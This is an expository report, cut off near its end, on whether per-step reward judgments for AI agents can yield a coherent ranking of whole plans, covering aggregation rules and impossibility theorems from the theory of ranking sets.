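# Can judgments of single steps yield a coherent ranking of whole plans?

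## Steps, plans and the rules that connect their values

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages, running code and editing files, and reads the result of each. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and the training procedure makes highly scored behavior more likely. The score is called the reward, and somebody has to decide how to assign it. One option is to judge each action separately and compute the value of the whole attempt from those judgments. This works only if the judgments of single actions determine a consistent ranking of whole attempts.

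Economists studied a closely related problem long before AI agents existed. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, survey what a ranking of single items implies about how to rank groups of them. For example, a college that has ranked individual applicants still has to decide which class of students it would rather admit.

### An agent at work

Suppose a user asks an agent to post a comment under an article, on a site that accepts comments only from logged-in users. This example, from *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), is enough to define the basic terms.

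A *step* is one action taken in one state, the situation the agent faces at that moment. Clicking "log in" on the article page is a step. A *plan* is an intended sequence of steps, such as opening the login page, entering the password, going back to the article, writing the comment and submitting it. The agent may depart from the plan, for example by clicking the wrong button, landing on an unrelated page and using the back button before it carries on. The *trajectory*, or run, is the sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, including states that no plan covers, such as the unrelated page. In a language-model agent, the model supplies the policy by giving each possible next action a probability, so one policy can produce many runs.

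An *outcome reward* is a single reward for the result of a whole trajectory. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. In this report's example, it is 1 if the comment appears under the article. Outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever an automatic check exists, but they don't show which step caused a failure. A *process reward* is a reward for each step. It gives denser feedback, but it takes more work to collect and is easier for the agent to exploit if the developer has specified it badly. The textbook defines the process reward of a complete solution as the sum of its step scores. This definition already includes an *aggregation rule*, the formula that turns step scores into one plan score, and summing is only one possible rule.

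A score for a whole run can reflect more than its result. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model reads a software-repair agent's finished run and scores it between 0 and 1 against a list of criteria. Two failed runs can get different scores because one came closer to the faulty code.

### What a judge may mean by a good step

Clicking "log in" looks like a detour when considered alone, because it takes the agent away from the page where it has to post, but the task cannot succeed without it. A judge asked whether the click was a good step could be assessing either the value of the step in itself or the value of taking it given what will probably follow.

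*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for models that solve mathematics problems. One kind of score shows whether the current step is correct, and the other estimates the chance of reaching the right final answer from that point. The two scores can differ because a logically correct step does not necessarily raise the chance of a correct answer, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes. A footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that researchers use the name "process reward model" for models that produce either kind of score.

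Developers usually estimate the forward-looking score by experiment. Zhang and colleagues had a model finish each solution eight times from a given step and recorded how many attempts reached the right answer. The score depends on the policy used to finish the solution as well as on the step, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may make mistakes after a right step.

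Xi and colleagues divide the forward-looking score further into promise, the expected chance of success after an action, and progress, the change in that chance due to the action. Suppose the chance of posting the comment is 0.5 on the article page, 0.7 after clicking "log in", 0.9 after entering the password and 1 after the comment is up. The three steps then have promise 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and progress 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The progress values add up to 0.5, which is the last chance minus the first, because the intermediate values cancel. The promise values add up to 2.6, which counts the same prospect three times and has no clear meaning.

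The right aggregation rule depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying the step scores, or taking the lowest, is reasonable when each score is the probability that the step is correct. Forward-looking scores, which estimate the chance of eventual success, overlap, so the last step's score summarizes the solution better. Their tests, in which a scoring model had to pick the best of eight solutions, supported this. The last score worked better for models trained on estimated chances of success, and the product or minimum worked better for models trained on correctness labels from people or an AI judge.

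Outside mathematics, it can be hard even to separate a step's own value from its context. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, describe data-analysis agents that guess the name of a column in a file, get an error message and learn the right name from it. Existing process reward models tended to treat such guesses as fatal, so the team scored correct steps 1, correctable errors 0.5 and irrecoverable errors 0. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label the steps of tool-using agents as +1 (helpful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (harmful). Under their rules, a step that depends on an earlier mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. The same action can therefore get different labels in different runs.

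### How much information a score carries

An *ordinal* judgment ranks one thing above another without measuring how much better it is. A *cardinal* judgment is a score whose differences can be compared in size, so that going from 2 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 9. A score can have comparable differences without having a meaningful zero, a point that separates helpful steps from harmful ones. Temperatures in Celsius, for example, have comparable differences but an arbitrary zero. A verdict of "good" or "bad" does separate helpful steps from harmful ones, but it doesn't measure how helpful or harmful they are.

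The zero matters when plans differ in length. Barberà and colleagues give the example of adding a second, less preferred candidate to a committee. The larger committee is better if that candidate is desirable and worse if the candidate is undesirable. The ranking of the two people is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine which committee is better. Similarly, a judge who knows only that one web search was more useful than another cannot tell whether a plan gains from including both.

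A zero that separates good items from bad ones is not enough by itself to rank sets either. *Dichotomous Preferences and Power Set Extensions* (Arlegi and Dimitrov, 2008) studies sets whose items are either good or bad, and characterizes two rules for ranking them. One puts the set with fewer bad items first and uses the good items only to break ties. The other subtracts the number of bad items from the number of good ones. Suppose one set has three good items and one bad, and another has only one good item. The subtraction rule favors the first set, by 2 to 1, while the rule that counts bad items first favors the second. Both rules rank all sets consistently, and under both a good item always improves a set and a bad item always worsens it. The judgments of single items do establish that a set with at least as many good items as another, and no more bad ones, is at least as good, but someone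 still has to decide how many good items make up for a bad one.

Many reward models learn their scores from comparisons. In the standard method, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe for steps in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the predicted probability that a judge prefers one step to another depends only on the difference between the two steps' scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. Decision theory has a similar result for utilities, the numbers that represent a person's preferences among gambles. As Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, utilities are unique only up to multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of any constant.

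### What a coherent lifting has to satisfy

*Lifting* means deriving a ranking of plans from judgments of their steps. For the result to count as coherent, one would want at least the following:

- The ranking is complete: of any two plans, it puts one ahead or places them level.
- It is transitive: if P is better than Q and Q better than R, then P is better than R.
- Replacing one step with a better one, and leaving the rest alone, improves the plan.
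- It is separable: the better of two parts stays the better whatever surrounds them.

Any formula that gives every plan a single number automatically meets the first two conditions. The others are more demanding, and plausible conditions of this sort can contradict each other. Kannai and Peleg proved this in 1984 for rankings of sets drawn from six or more objects, and *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) restates their theorem. Separability is also a doubtful requirement. For example, logging in is better than skipping the login if the agent then posts a comment, but worse if the agent only has to summarize the article.

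### Three plans and four rules

In this example, a judge has scored the steps of three plans from 0 to 10. Plan P has scores of 9, 9 and 2, plan Q has 6, 6 and 6, and plan R has five steps that each score 5. The product rule multiplies the scores after dividing each by ten, so that each can be read as a probability.

| Rule | P (9, 9, 2) | Q (6, 6, 6) | R (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
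| Sum | 20 | 18 | 25 | R, P, Q |
| Mean | 6.67 | 6 | 5 | P, Q, R |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 | 5 | Q, R, P |
| Product | 0.162 | 0.216 | 0.031 | Q, P, R |

The four rules produce four different rankings from the same scores, and every plan comes last under at least one of them.

A majority vote among the sum, the mean and the minimum produces a cycle, even though each rule is transitive. P beats Q by two votes to one (sum and mean), Q beats R by two to one (mean and minimum), and R beats P by two to one (sum and minimum). Adding a fourth vote for the product does not give a coherent ranking either, because Q still beats R while both tie with P.

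The conditions above rule out some of the candidates. The minimum fails because raising one of P's nines to a ten leaves P's minimum at 2, so a better step does not always make a better plan. The mean fails separability when parts differ in length. A single step of 6 has a higher mean than two steps of 5, but adding a step of 1 to each changes the means to 3.5 and 3.67, which reverses the order. The sum meets all the conditions, as does the product when no score is zero, but the two rules rank different plans best and worst, so the conditions alone do not determine a ranking.

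The sum also means little unless the scale has a trustworthy zero. If the judge had scored every step 3 points lower, the totals would be 11 for P, 9 for Q and 10 for R, and P would replace R in first place. At 5 points lower, the totals are 5, 3 and 0, the same order as the mean gives. Such shifts don't affect the mean's ranking, but the mean needs cardinal scores. If the nines become sevens, the order of the individual steps is unchanged, but Q overtakes P on the mean. The product depends on the unit. Without the division by ten, it comes to 162, 216 and 3,125, and R moves from last place to first. Only the minimum works with ordinal judgments, provided the judge can compare steps across plans.

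Developers make these choices for various reasons. Qiu and colleagues describe the sum and the mean as the typical rules. The system in *SeekJudge* (2026), built to train agents that operate a computer, averages its step scores so that a longer run gets no extra reward. A sum of positive scores would reward the agent for adding steps during training. Developers also use the minimum and the last score, which *VersaPRM* (2025) considers alongside the mean for reasoning in several subjects. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, maximum and mean on mathematics problems. The mean did slightly better, but the researchers adopted the minimum, reasoning that a single error invalidates a proof.

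The choice between summing and averaging step scores can change which runs a developer selects. Fan and colleagues scored each good step 1 and every other step 0, then had models select one of eight runs on each task in GAIA, a set of research questions for agents with web access. Selecting by the mean, which is the share of good steps, worked better than selecting by the sum, which is their number, with all five models tested. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share led to a correct answer 45.3% of the time, against 37.7% for the number. But the share can stay high when an agent gives up early. The smallest agent whose runs they labeled tended to do this on hard tasks, so it had a fairly high share of correct steps despite having the lowest success rate.

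### The kinds of evidence

Theorems can prove that no ranking meets a given set of conditions, or that only one type of formula does. These results apply to any judge who accepts the conditions, but they do not show whether anyone should accept them. Theorems can also start from a ranking of whole plans and show whether any step scores fit it and how much those scores can vary.

Thought experiments can test the conditions themselves. A convincing case in which good steps add up to a bad whole is a reason to give up separability, at least for people who share the intuition. Experiments on people measure how ratings of single moments relate to ratings of whole episodes. They provide stronger evidence about the judgments developers are likely to collect than about which judgments are right.

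Training experiments show what an agent learns from step rewards or outcome rewards, though each result depends on the particular model, task and aggregation rule. Tests of AI judges address the more basic question of whether step scores are accurate and whether they agree with the same judge's verdict on the whole run.

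## Impossibility theorems for ranking sets

The simplest theorems about lifting treat a plan as a set, a collection without order or repetition. The steps of a real plan come in an order and can repeat, which the theorems on sequences take into account. But sets are enough to show how plausible conditions on a ranking can contradict each other.

### Three ways to read a set

Suppose a judge prefers x to y. Barberà and colleagues describe six defensible ways for that judge to rank the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}. The right one depends on what the sets represent.

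A set can stand for possible outcomes, of which exactly one will occur. Economists call the situation complete uncertainty when the judge knows which outcomes are possible but has no probabilities for them. If x is better than y, then {x} is better than {x, y}, because getting x for sure is better than risking y. Likewise, {x, y} is better than {y}, because a chance of x is better than getting y for sure. An extreme pessimist, who looks only at the worst outcome, would instead rank {x, y} equal to {y}, and an extreme optimist, who looks only at the best, would rank it equal to {x}.

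A set can also be a menu from which the judge will later pick one item. Someone who prefers x to y and cares only about the final pick is indifferent between {x} and {x, y}, since both offer x. Someone who might change their mind, or who suspects x will be sold out by then, prefers {x, y}. Someone who cares only about having a choice ranks {x} and {y} equally, and {x, y} above both.

Finally, a set can be a bundle of things that come together, like the committee described earlier. The rank of {x, y} then depends on which of x and y are desirable.

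All three readings apply to plans. A plan with uncertain results corresponds to a set of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. For example, if an agent submits a comment through an unreliable form, the comment may appear once, appear twice or vanish. A plan viewed as a list of steps is a bundle, because the agent carries out every step. The menu reading suits a single step when the judge values it for what the agent can do next. Logging in, for instance, lets the agent comment, vote or edit a profile.

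Menus are fairly easy to rank coherently. Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by Kreps about rankings that have no ties and always place a menu above any smaller menu it contains. Every such ranking could come from someone who is unsure of their future preferences and maximizes the expected value of their later pick. The best-known contradictions arise when sets represent possible outcomes.

### Dominance and independence

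Kannai and Peleg's theorem of 1984 uses two axioms. Both assume that the judge has already ranked the single objects without ties.

- *Dominance*: adding an object that is better than everything in a set makes the set better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- *Independence*: if set A is better than set B, adding the same new object to both does not make B better than A. The two sets may become level.

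Both conditions are plausible when the sets contain a plan's possible outcomes. If a comment may appear once or twice, adding the possibility that it vanishes makes the plan worse. If one plan is better than another, adding the same risk to both seems to be no reason to prefer the other.

Kannai and Peleg proved that with six or more objects, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets satisfies both axioms. The proof below follows the version in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, by Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss. The objects are numbered from worst to best, and the numbers don't measure how much better one object is than another.

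### The proof

The first part is a lemma: any set is exactly as good as the set that contains only its best and worst members.

By dominance, {1, 2} is better than {1}, so by independence, adding 3 to both makes {1, 2, 3} at least as good as {1, 3}. By dominance, {3} is also better than {2, 3}, so by independence, adding 1 to both makes {1, 3} at least as good as {1, 2, 3}. Therefore {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3} are equally good.

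The same argument works for larger sets. If we start with the worst member alone and add the others in rising order, leaving out the best, every addition improves the set, so the result is better than the worst member alone. Adding the best member to both sets then shows that the full set is at least as good as the best-and-worst pair. If we instead start with the best member alone and add the others in falling order, leaving out the worst, every addition makes the set worse, so the result is worse than the best member alone. Adding the worst member to both sets then shows that the pair is at least as good as the full set.

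The contradiction comes from comparing {4} with {2, 5}. Suppose that {4} is better.

1. Add 1 to both. By independence, {1, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 5}.
2. By the lemma, {1, 4} is level with {1, 2, 3, 4}, and {1, 2, 5} is level with {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.
3. So {1, 2, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. But adding 5 to {1, 2, 3, 4} has to improve it, by dominance.

Since the ranking is complete, {2, 5} must therefore be at least as good as {4}.

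1. By dominance, {4} is better than {3, 4}, which is better than {3}. So {2, 5} is better than {3}.
2. Add 6 to both. By independence, {2, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 6}.
3. By the lemma, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is then at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. But adding 2 to {3, 4, 5, 6} has to make it worse, by dominance.

Both answers lead to a contradiction, so no such ranking exists. With more than six objects, the same argument applies to any six of them. For five objects, a ranking that satisfies both axioms does exist, as Maly (2022) notes in *Ranking Sets of Objects: The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results*.

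### What each rule gives up

Any formula that gives each set a number yields a complete and transitive ranking, so it must violate dominance or independence when there are six or more objects. More precise scores don't help, because the proof uses only the order of the objects.

The table shows which axiom some common rules break. "Best, then worst" compares the best members and uses the worst members to break ties. Leximin compares the worst members, then the second worst, and so on. If one set runs out first, the larger set wins.

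| Rule | Dominance | Independence | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | fails | holds | Adding 1 to {5} raises the total from 5 to 6 |
| Product of scores between 0 and 1 | fails | holds | Adding 0.9 to {0.5} lowers the product to 0.45 |
| Minimum | fails | holds | Adding 8 to {5} leaves the minimum at 5 |
| Mean | holds | fails | {5} beats {1, 8} by 5 to 4.5, but with 0 added to both it loses by 2.5 to 3 |
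| Best, then worst | holds | fails | {1, 3} beats {2}, but {2, 4} beats {1, 3, 4} |
| Leximin | holds | fails | {2, 3} beats {2}, but {2, 4} beats {2, 3, 4} |

Ranking sets by the sum of their members' scores fails wherever the zero of the scale is placed. Given any three objects with different scores, the middle score must be positive, because adding the middle object to the lowest has to raise the total, but it must also be negative, because adding the middle object to the highest has to lower the total. Ranking sets by the product of positive scores fails too, because it is the same as ranking them by the sum of the scores' logarithms.

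The minimum satisfies half of dominance, since adding a new worst member always lowers it but adding a new best member doesn't change it. The mean breaks independence, as it did separability, because an added member has more weight in a smaller set. When a developer averages step scores, one bad step therefore lowers a short plan's score more than a long plan's.

According to Barberà and colleagues, Kannai and Peleg credit Peter Fishburn with remarking that dominance tends to exclude rankings by total goodness, while independence is meant to exclude rankings by average goodness. The theorem shows that the two conditions together also exclude every other complete ranking.

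### A stronger axiom and a computer search

Barberà and Pattanaik proved a companion theorem, also in 1984, that needs only three objects. It weakens dominance and strengthens independence:

- *Simple dominance*: if x is better than y, then {x} is better than {x, y}, and {x, y} is better than {y}.
- *Strict independence*: if A is better than B, then A stays better than B when the same new object joins both. They may not become level.

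Since {3} is better than {2, 3}, adding 1 to both makes {1, 3} better than {1, 2, 3}. Since {1, 2} is better than {1}, adding 3 to both makes {1, 2, 3} better than {1, 3}. These two results contradict each other, which proves the theorem. The proof does not require the ranking to be complete or even transitive, so leaving some sets unranked does not avoid the contradiction.

Simple dominance is compatible with ordinary independence, but combining them severely restricts how sets can be ranked. In *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives*, Barbera, Barrett and Pattanaik (1984) showed that two fairly mild axioms of this kind make every set equivalent to the set containing only its best and worst members. A plan with one excellent possible outcome, one terrible one and eight good ones would then be no better than a plan with the same best and worst outcomes and eight poor ones.

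Geist and Endriss searched for such contradictions by computer. They first proved that, for axioms of a certain logical form, a contradiction with a given number of objects carries over to every larger number, so they only had to check small cases. They translated each case into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values makes a formula true. The search covered 20 axioms from the literature, about a million combinations of them, and up to eight objects, which form 255 non-empty sets. It found 84 impossibility theorems. In each, dropping any axiom or using fewer objects removes the contradiction.

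All but one of the 84 involve some form of independence. The exception combines two axioms that contradict each other directly. Dominance, by contrast, is dispensable. For instance, with five objects, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies all three of these conditions:

- strict independence;
- *simple uncertainty aversion*: a certain middling outcome is better than a set with one better and one worse outcome;
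- *monotone consistency*: if A is at least as good as B, then A and B combined are at least as good as B.

The search also exposed an error in the literature. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu had published a theorem in 2000 that characterized a rule by four axioms. The rule compares the worst outcomes of two sets and uses the best to break ties. Barberà and colleagues repeated the theorem in their survey. Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that the rule breaks independence, which is one of the four axioms. Geist and Endriss found that no transitive ranking at all satisfies the four together once there are four objects. Their proof is short:

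1. By uncertainty aversion, {3} is better than {2, 4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 3} at least as good as {1, 2, 4}.
2. By simple dominance, {1, 2} is better than {1}. Adding 4 to both makes {1, 2, 4} at least as good as {1, 4}.
3. So {1, 3} is at least as good as {1, 4}. But the fourth axiom, *simple top monotonicity*, makes {1, 4} better, because 4 is better than 3 and both are better than 1.

Specialists had accepted these axioms as consistent. A developer who writes down a few reasonable conditions for ranking plans therefore has little reason to trust, without checking, that those conditions are consistent.

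### How far the theorem reaches plans

Kannai and Peleg's theorem applies most directly to plans with uncertain results, when the judge can order the results but has no probabilities for them. The theorem holds whenever there are at least six distinct results and the judge has to rank every possible set of them.

Describing plans by both their outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes avoids the impossibility, because plans can then be ranked by expected value. Suppose a new outcome gets a 10% chance under two plans, and the chances of the old outcomes shrink in proportion. Each plan's expected value becomes 90% of what it was plus the same amount, so the order of the plans stays the same. Expected value also satisfies dominance, since adding a possible outcome better than all the others raises it. Ranking sets by their mean may not preserve the order, because the mean treats all outcomes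 as equally likely, which gives the same new outcome a larger probability in a smaller set. Using expected value requires a judge who can estimate the probabilities and say how much better one outcome is than another.

The theorem is much less of a problem for ranking plans seen as bundles of steps, because dominance is implausible there. If an agent has posted a useful comment, correcting a typo in it may be worth less than anything else the agent did and still improve the plan. Ranking plans by the sum of their steps' values violates dominance in such cases, but that is no reason to reject the sum. Maly makes the same distinction, holding that dominance suits rankings that reflect average quality, such as those of possible outcomes, while independence suits bundles whose values add up.

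Maly mentions an exception, elected committees whose members have an unknown influence on decisions. The members serve together, but both axioms still look natural. A plan would be similar if one of its steps would decide the result but nobody knew which. Adding a step worse than all the others could then reasonably count against the plan.

### Three ways out

Developers who want to keep something close to both axioms can leave some plans unranked, weaken the axioms or restrict which sets they rank.

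A partial ranking can satisfy dominance and independence with any number of objects. It ranks set A at least as high as set B if A's best member is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. This leaves {1, 3} and {2} unranked against each other, because {1, 3} has the better best member and {2} has the better worst member. Among the plans scored earlier, it ranks Q above R and leaves P unranked against both.

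With six objects, the rule leaves 396 of the 1,953 pairs of non-empty sets unranked, about a fifth, and ranks another 198 as ties. The gaps are difficult to fill because, as Barberà and colleagues show, this is the only neutral, transitive ranking that satisfies both axioms when there are four or more objects. A neutral ranking depends only on the order of the objects, not on which objects they are. Geist and Endriss found that with four objects, no transitive ranking, complete or partial, satisfies uncertainty aversion together with dominance and independence, even without neutrality. A judge who always prefers a sure middling result to a gamble therefore cannot avoid the impossibility by leaving some pairs unranked.

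Independence must be weakened substantially to avoid the contradiction. The proof above adds only objects that are better than everything in both sets or worse than everything in both, so restricting independence to such additions changes nothing. The contradiction disappears if independence is kept only for additions at the bottom and for pairs of sets with no members in common. Barberà and colleagues report that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies strict versions of these conditions together with neutrality and dominance. But Geist and Endriss found that the contradiction returns, with eight objects, if a preference between sets must also hold after a new best and a new worst object are added simultaneously.

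Restricting which sets are ranked can be more effective. Maly notes that with six objects, leaving out only the set {1, 2} makes dominance and independence compatible. Leaving out a set that contains both 1 and 6 leaves them incompatible, because the impossibility proof never uses such a set.

Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran (2019), in *Preference Orders on Families of Sets*, studied a natural kind of restriction. Imagine research groups that need offices along a single hallway, where each group must get an unbroken stretch of rooms. Only unbroken stretches need a rank. More generally, they drew the objects as points, connected some of them by lines, and ranked only the sets whose points hang together. For connected diagrams, they proved two results about dominance and strict independence:

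- Every order of the objects can give rise to a suitable ranking of the sets exactly when the diagram is a tree, meaning that it has no loops.
- At least one order can do so exactly when the diagram is bipartite, meaning that its points fall into two groups with lines only between the groups.

A hallway is a tree, so neither impossibility theorem holds for its stretches. Forecasts given as ranges have the same structure. Suppose a judge expects each plan to complete between some lowest and some highest number of tasks, with every number in between possible. Ranking the ranges by their midpoints satisfies dominance, because extending a range upward raises its midpoint and extending it downward lowers it. This ranking also satisfies strict independence. If a number outside two different ranges can be added to both without leaving a gap, it must lie just above both, just below both or exactly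 between them, and in all three cases the better range stays better. The midpoint of such a range is also its mean, which failed as a ranking in the table because {1, 8} has gaps.

Maly proved that, for arbitrary families of sets, it is NP-complete to decide whether a complete ranking satisfies dominance and independence, given a list of the sets and one order of the objects. A proposed ranking is quick to check, but no known method finds one in a reasonable time for every large family. Deciding whether such a ranking exists for every order of the objects belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder. If the family is described by a compact rule instead of a list of its sets, the difficulty can grow exponentially. These results concern the worst cases among large collections, and Maly points out that many real votes involve no more than ten candidates.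 Partial rankings are easier, because for one given order of the objects, a fast procedure finds one that satisfies dominance and strict independence whenever one exists.

### Recent work on lifting rules

The theorems so far assume that the judge sticks to one way of ranking sets. In *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, Chang (2026) studies judges who switch. Chang starts with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that affects 600 people. One program saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain program when told how many would survive and the gamble when told how many would die. In both versions they presumably agree that saving 600 is better than saving 200, which is better than saving none. On Chang's account, they switch between comparing the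 worst outcomes and comparing the best ones.

Chang proved that changing the judge's ranking of single outcomes cannot, in general, reproduce such a switch. The proof assumes only that each lifting rule ranks one-member sets the way the judge ranks their members. If {x} and {y} keep the same order after the switch, the judge's ranking of x and y cannot have changed, so the difference in how sets are ranked must come from the rule. Consistent judgments of single outcomes therefore do not guarantee consistent judgments of plans, since the wording of a question can change how a judge combines the single judgments.

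Chang also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible lifting rule, whether it always turns a transitive ranking of outcomes into a transitive ranking of sets. One simple rule that fails counts B as at least as good as A whenever some member of B is at least as good as some member of A. If larger numbers are better, {1, 4} is then at least as good as {3}, and {2} is at least as good as {1, 4}, but {2} is not at least as good as {3}. Rules that rank sets by a numerical score avoid this problem. So do rules that use a fixed list of tests and count B as at least as good as A when B passes every test that A passes. The partial ranking by best and worst members is a rule of this second kind. It has two tests for each object z, which are whether the set contains anything at least as good as z and whether everything in the set is at least as good as z.

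In *From order lifting to social ranking*, Ravier, Konieczny and colleagues asked whether lifting can be reversed. They used three established methods to derive a ranking of individual items from a ranking of all groups, then tried to lift it back to the groups. No lifting rule always recovers the original group ranking, because a ranking of items contains no information about how the items affect each other in a group.

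Recovering a ranking of items from a ranking of groups works better. When the ranking of groups had been derived from a ranking of items, two of the three methods recovered the items' order under all five lifting rules that the researchers examined. These two methods differ when some groups are missing from the data. One compares two items by swapping one for the other in otherwise identical groups and counting which item more often gives the higher-ranked group. It may tie two items, but it never reverses their true order. The other favors items that appear in the highest-ranked groups, and with incomplete data it can rank the items in the reverse of their true order.

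## Theorems on sequences and when step values must add up

A ranking of plans is separable if the better of two parts stays better whatever steps surround them. Ranking plans by the sum of their step scores is separable in this sense. Several theorems give a partial converse, that a separable ranking meeting a few further conditions must be a ranking by sums, even if the judge never adds anything. These conditions differ between theorems and determine which plans each theorem covers.

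### Repeated steps in any order

A *multiset* is an unordered collection that may contain the same item more than once. Sertel and Slinko (2007), in *Ranking Committees, Income Streams or Multisets*, studied rankings of multisets of a fixed size, such as parliaments whose members belong to a few parties. Plans can be treated as multisets if every step has one of a few grades and only the number of steps with each grade matters. Below, grade 1 is the best, and {1, 3, 3} denotes a plan with one step of grade 1 and two of grade 3.

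Their definition of a *consistent* ranking is a form of separability for plans of equal length. When the judge adds the same further steps to two such plans, the choice of steps must not affect which plan ranks higher. This condition produces a single ranking for each shorter length, and the ranking of single steps must match the grades.

With three grades, consistency determines all but one of the comparisons between two-step plans. For example, {1, 2} beats {1, 3} because grade 2 beats grade 3, and {1, 2} beats {2, 2} because grade 1 beats grade 2. The exception is {1, 3} against {2, 2}, where the judge may prefer either plan or find them equally good.

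Sertel and Slinko proved that with three grades, every consistent ranking of plans of a fixed length has an *additive representation*, which assigns each grade a number so that the better plan always has the higher total. The numbers can be 1 for the best grade, 0 for the worst and some γ between 0 and 1 for the middle grade. γ is above 1/2 if the judge prefers {2, 2} to {1, 3} and below 1/2 if the preference is reversed.

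Comparing longer plans narrows the range of possible values for γ. Three-step plans add two thresholds, because {2, 2, 2} beats {1, 3, 3} only if γ is above 1/3 and beats {1, 1, 3} only if γ is above 2/3. In general, the thresholds for plans with k steps are the fractions whose denominators are k or less. Three-step plans therefore allow four rankings without ties, and ten-step plans allow 32.

Sertel and Slinko show how to use this to measure impatience. The items are dollars, graded by when they are paid: now, in one month or in two months. If a person finds $120 in one month exactly as good as $80 now and $40 in two months, γ is 2/3. If the person likes the single payment better than $60 now and $60 in two months, but less than $80 now and $40 in two months, γ lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Comparing the single payment with $72 now and $48 in two months then shows whether γ is above or below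 3/5.

Ordinal comparisons of plans can thus produce cardinal scores for steps. But the order of the grades does not determine γ, so somebody has to compare whole plans or choose a value. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, chose 1/2 for correctable errors. If a developer adds these scores, a correct step and an irrecoverable error together count as much as two correctable errors.

The theorem does not extend to plans of different lengths. Sertel and Slinko give a ranking of all plans with up to two steps that no scores can reproduce. It places {2, 2} above {1, 3}, {1} above {2, 3}, and {3, 3} above {2}. The first two preferences require the score of grade 2 to be more than twice that of grade 3, but the third requires it to be less than twice. The preferences also contradict each other directly once plans can have a third step. Adding a grade-3 step to {1} and {2, 3} puts {1, 3} above {2,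 3, 3}, so {2, 2} must also rank above {2, 3, 3}. But adding a grade-2 step to {3, 3} and {2} puts {2, 3, 3} above {2, 2}.

### A fourth grade

With four grades, there are 12 consistent rankings of two-step plans without ties. Ten of them have additive representations and two do not. One of the two exceptions includes these preferences:

- {1, 3} over {2, 2};
- {2, 4} over {3, 3};
- {2, 3} over {1, 4}.

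None of these preferences looks unreasonable. The judge accepts a slightly worse step in return for a slightly better one, but does not accept the worst grade in return for the best. Yet no scores for the grades fit all three preferences. The first two together imply that one step of each grade from 1 to 4 has a higher total score than two steps of grade 2 and two of grade 3. Subtracting one step of grade 2 and one of grade 3 from both sides leaves {1, 4} with a higher total than {2, 3}, which contradicts the third preference.

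With three steps, the judge's preferences go round in a circle:

1. Adding a fourth-grade step to the first pair puts {1, 3, 4} above {2, 2, 4}.
2. Adding a second-grade step to the next pair puts {2, 2, 4} above {2, 3, 3}.
3. Adding a third-grade step to the last pair puts {2, 3, 3} above {1, 3, 4}.

So no consistent ranking of three-step plans extends this ranking of pairs. The other exception reverses all three preferences and fails in the same way.

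Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give ties in the three comparisons above and agree with both rankings everywhere else. For three-step plans, Sertel and Slinko counted 128 consistent rankings without ties. Additive scores reproduce 80 of them exactly and another 30 except for ties of this kind. The remaining 18 contradict every possible set of scores outright.

They also proved that, for any number of grades and any plan length, there is a greater length to which no ranking without ties can be extended consistently unless it has an additive representation. The proof generalizes the argument about pairs. If no step scores reproduce the ranking, a standard result on systems of linear inequalities gives a list of preferences, some perhaps repeated, in which the winning plans together contain exactly the same steps as the losing plans. In the example, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3} together contain the same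 six steps as {2, 2}, {3, 3} and {1, 4}. Joining the winners into one long plan and the losers into another gives the same plan twice, but consistency requires one to be better than the other.

The proof guarantees a contradiction only at a very large plan length. With n grades and plans of k steps, that length is k to the power n + 1, multiplied by n to the power n/2 + 1. For two-step plans with four grades, this is 2,048 steps, although the contradiction already appears at three. Tests on short plans can therefore miss the problem unless the tester also checks whether some set of scores fits the answers. Sertel and Slinko regard a short-plan ranking without such scores as an early sign that the judge will not be able to rank long plans consistently.

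### Plans that never repeat a step

An older theorem about probability, by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg (1959), shows that the contradiction may never appear when a plan cannot repeat a step. In 1931, Bruno de Finetti had proposed axioms for judging which of two events is more likely without giving either a number. Under his main axiom, a form of separability, adding the same new possibilities to two events does not change which is more likely. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko, 2011) restates the theorem, which is that every ranking that satisfies de Finetti's axioms comes from numerical probabilities when there are up to four basic possibilities, but some rankings do not when there are five.

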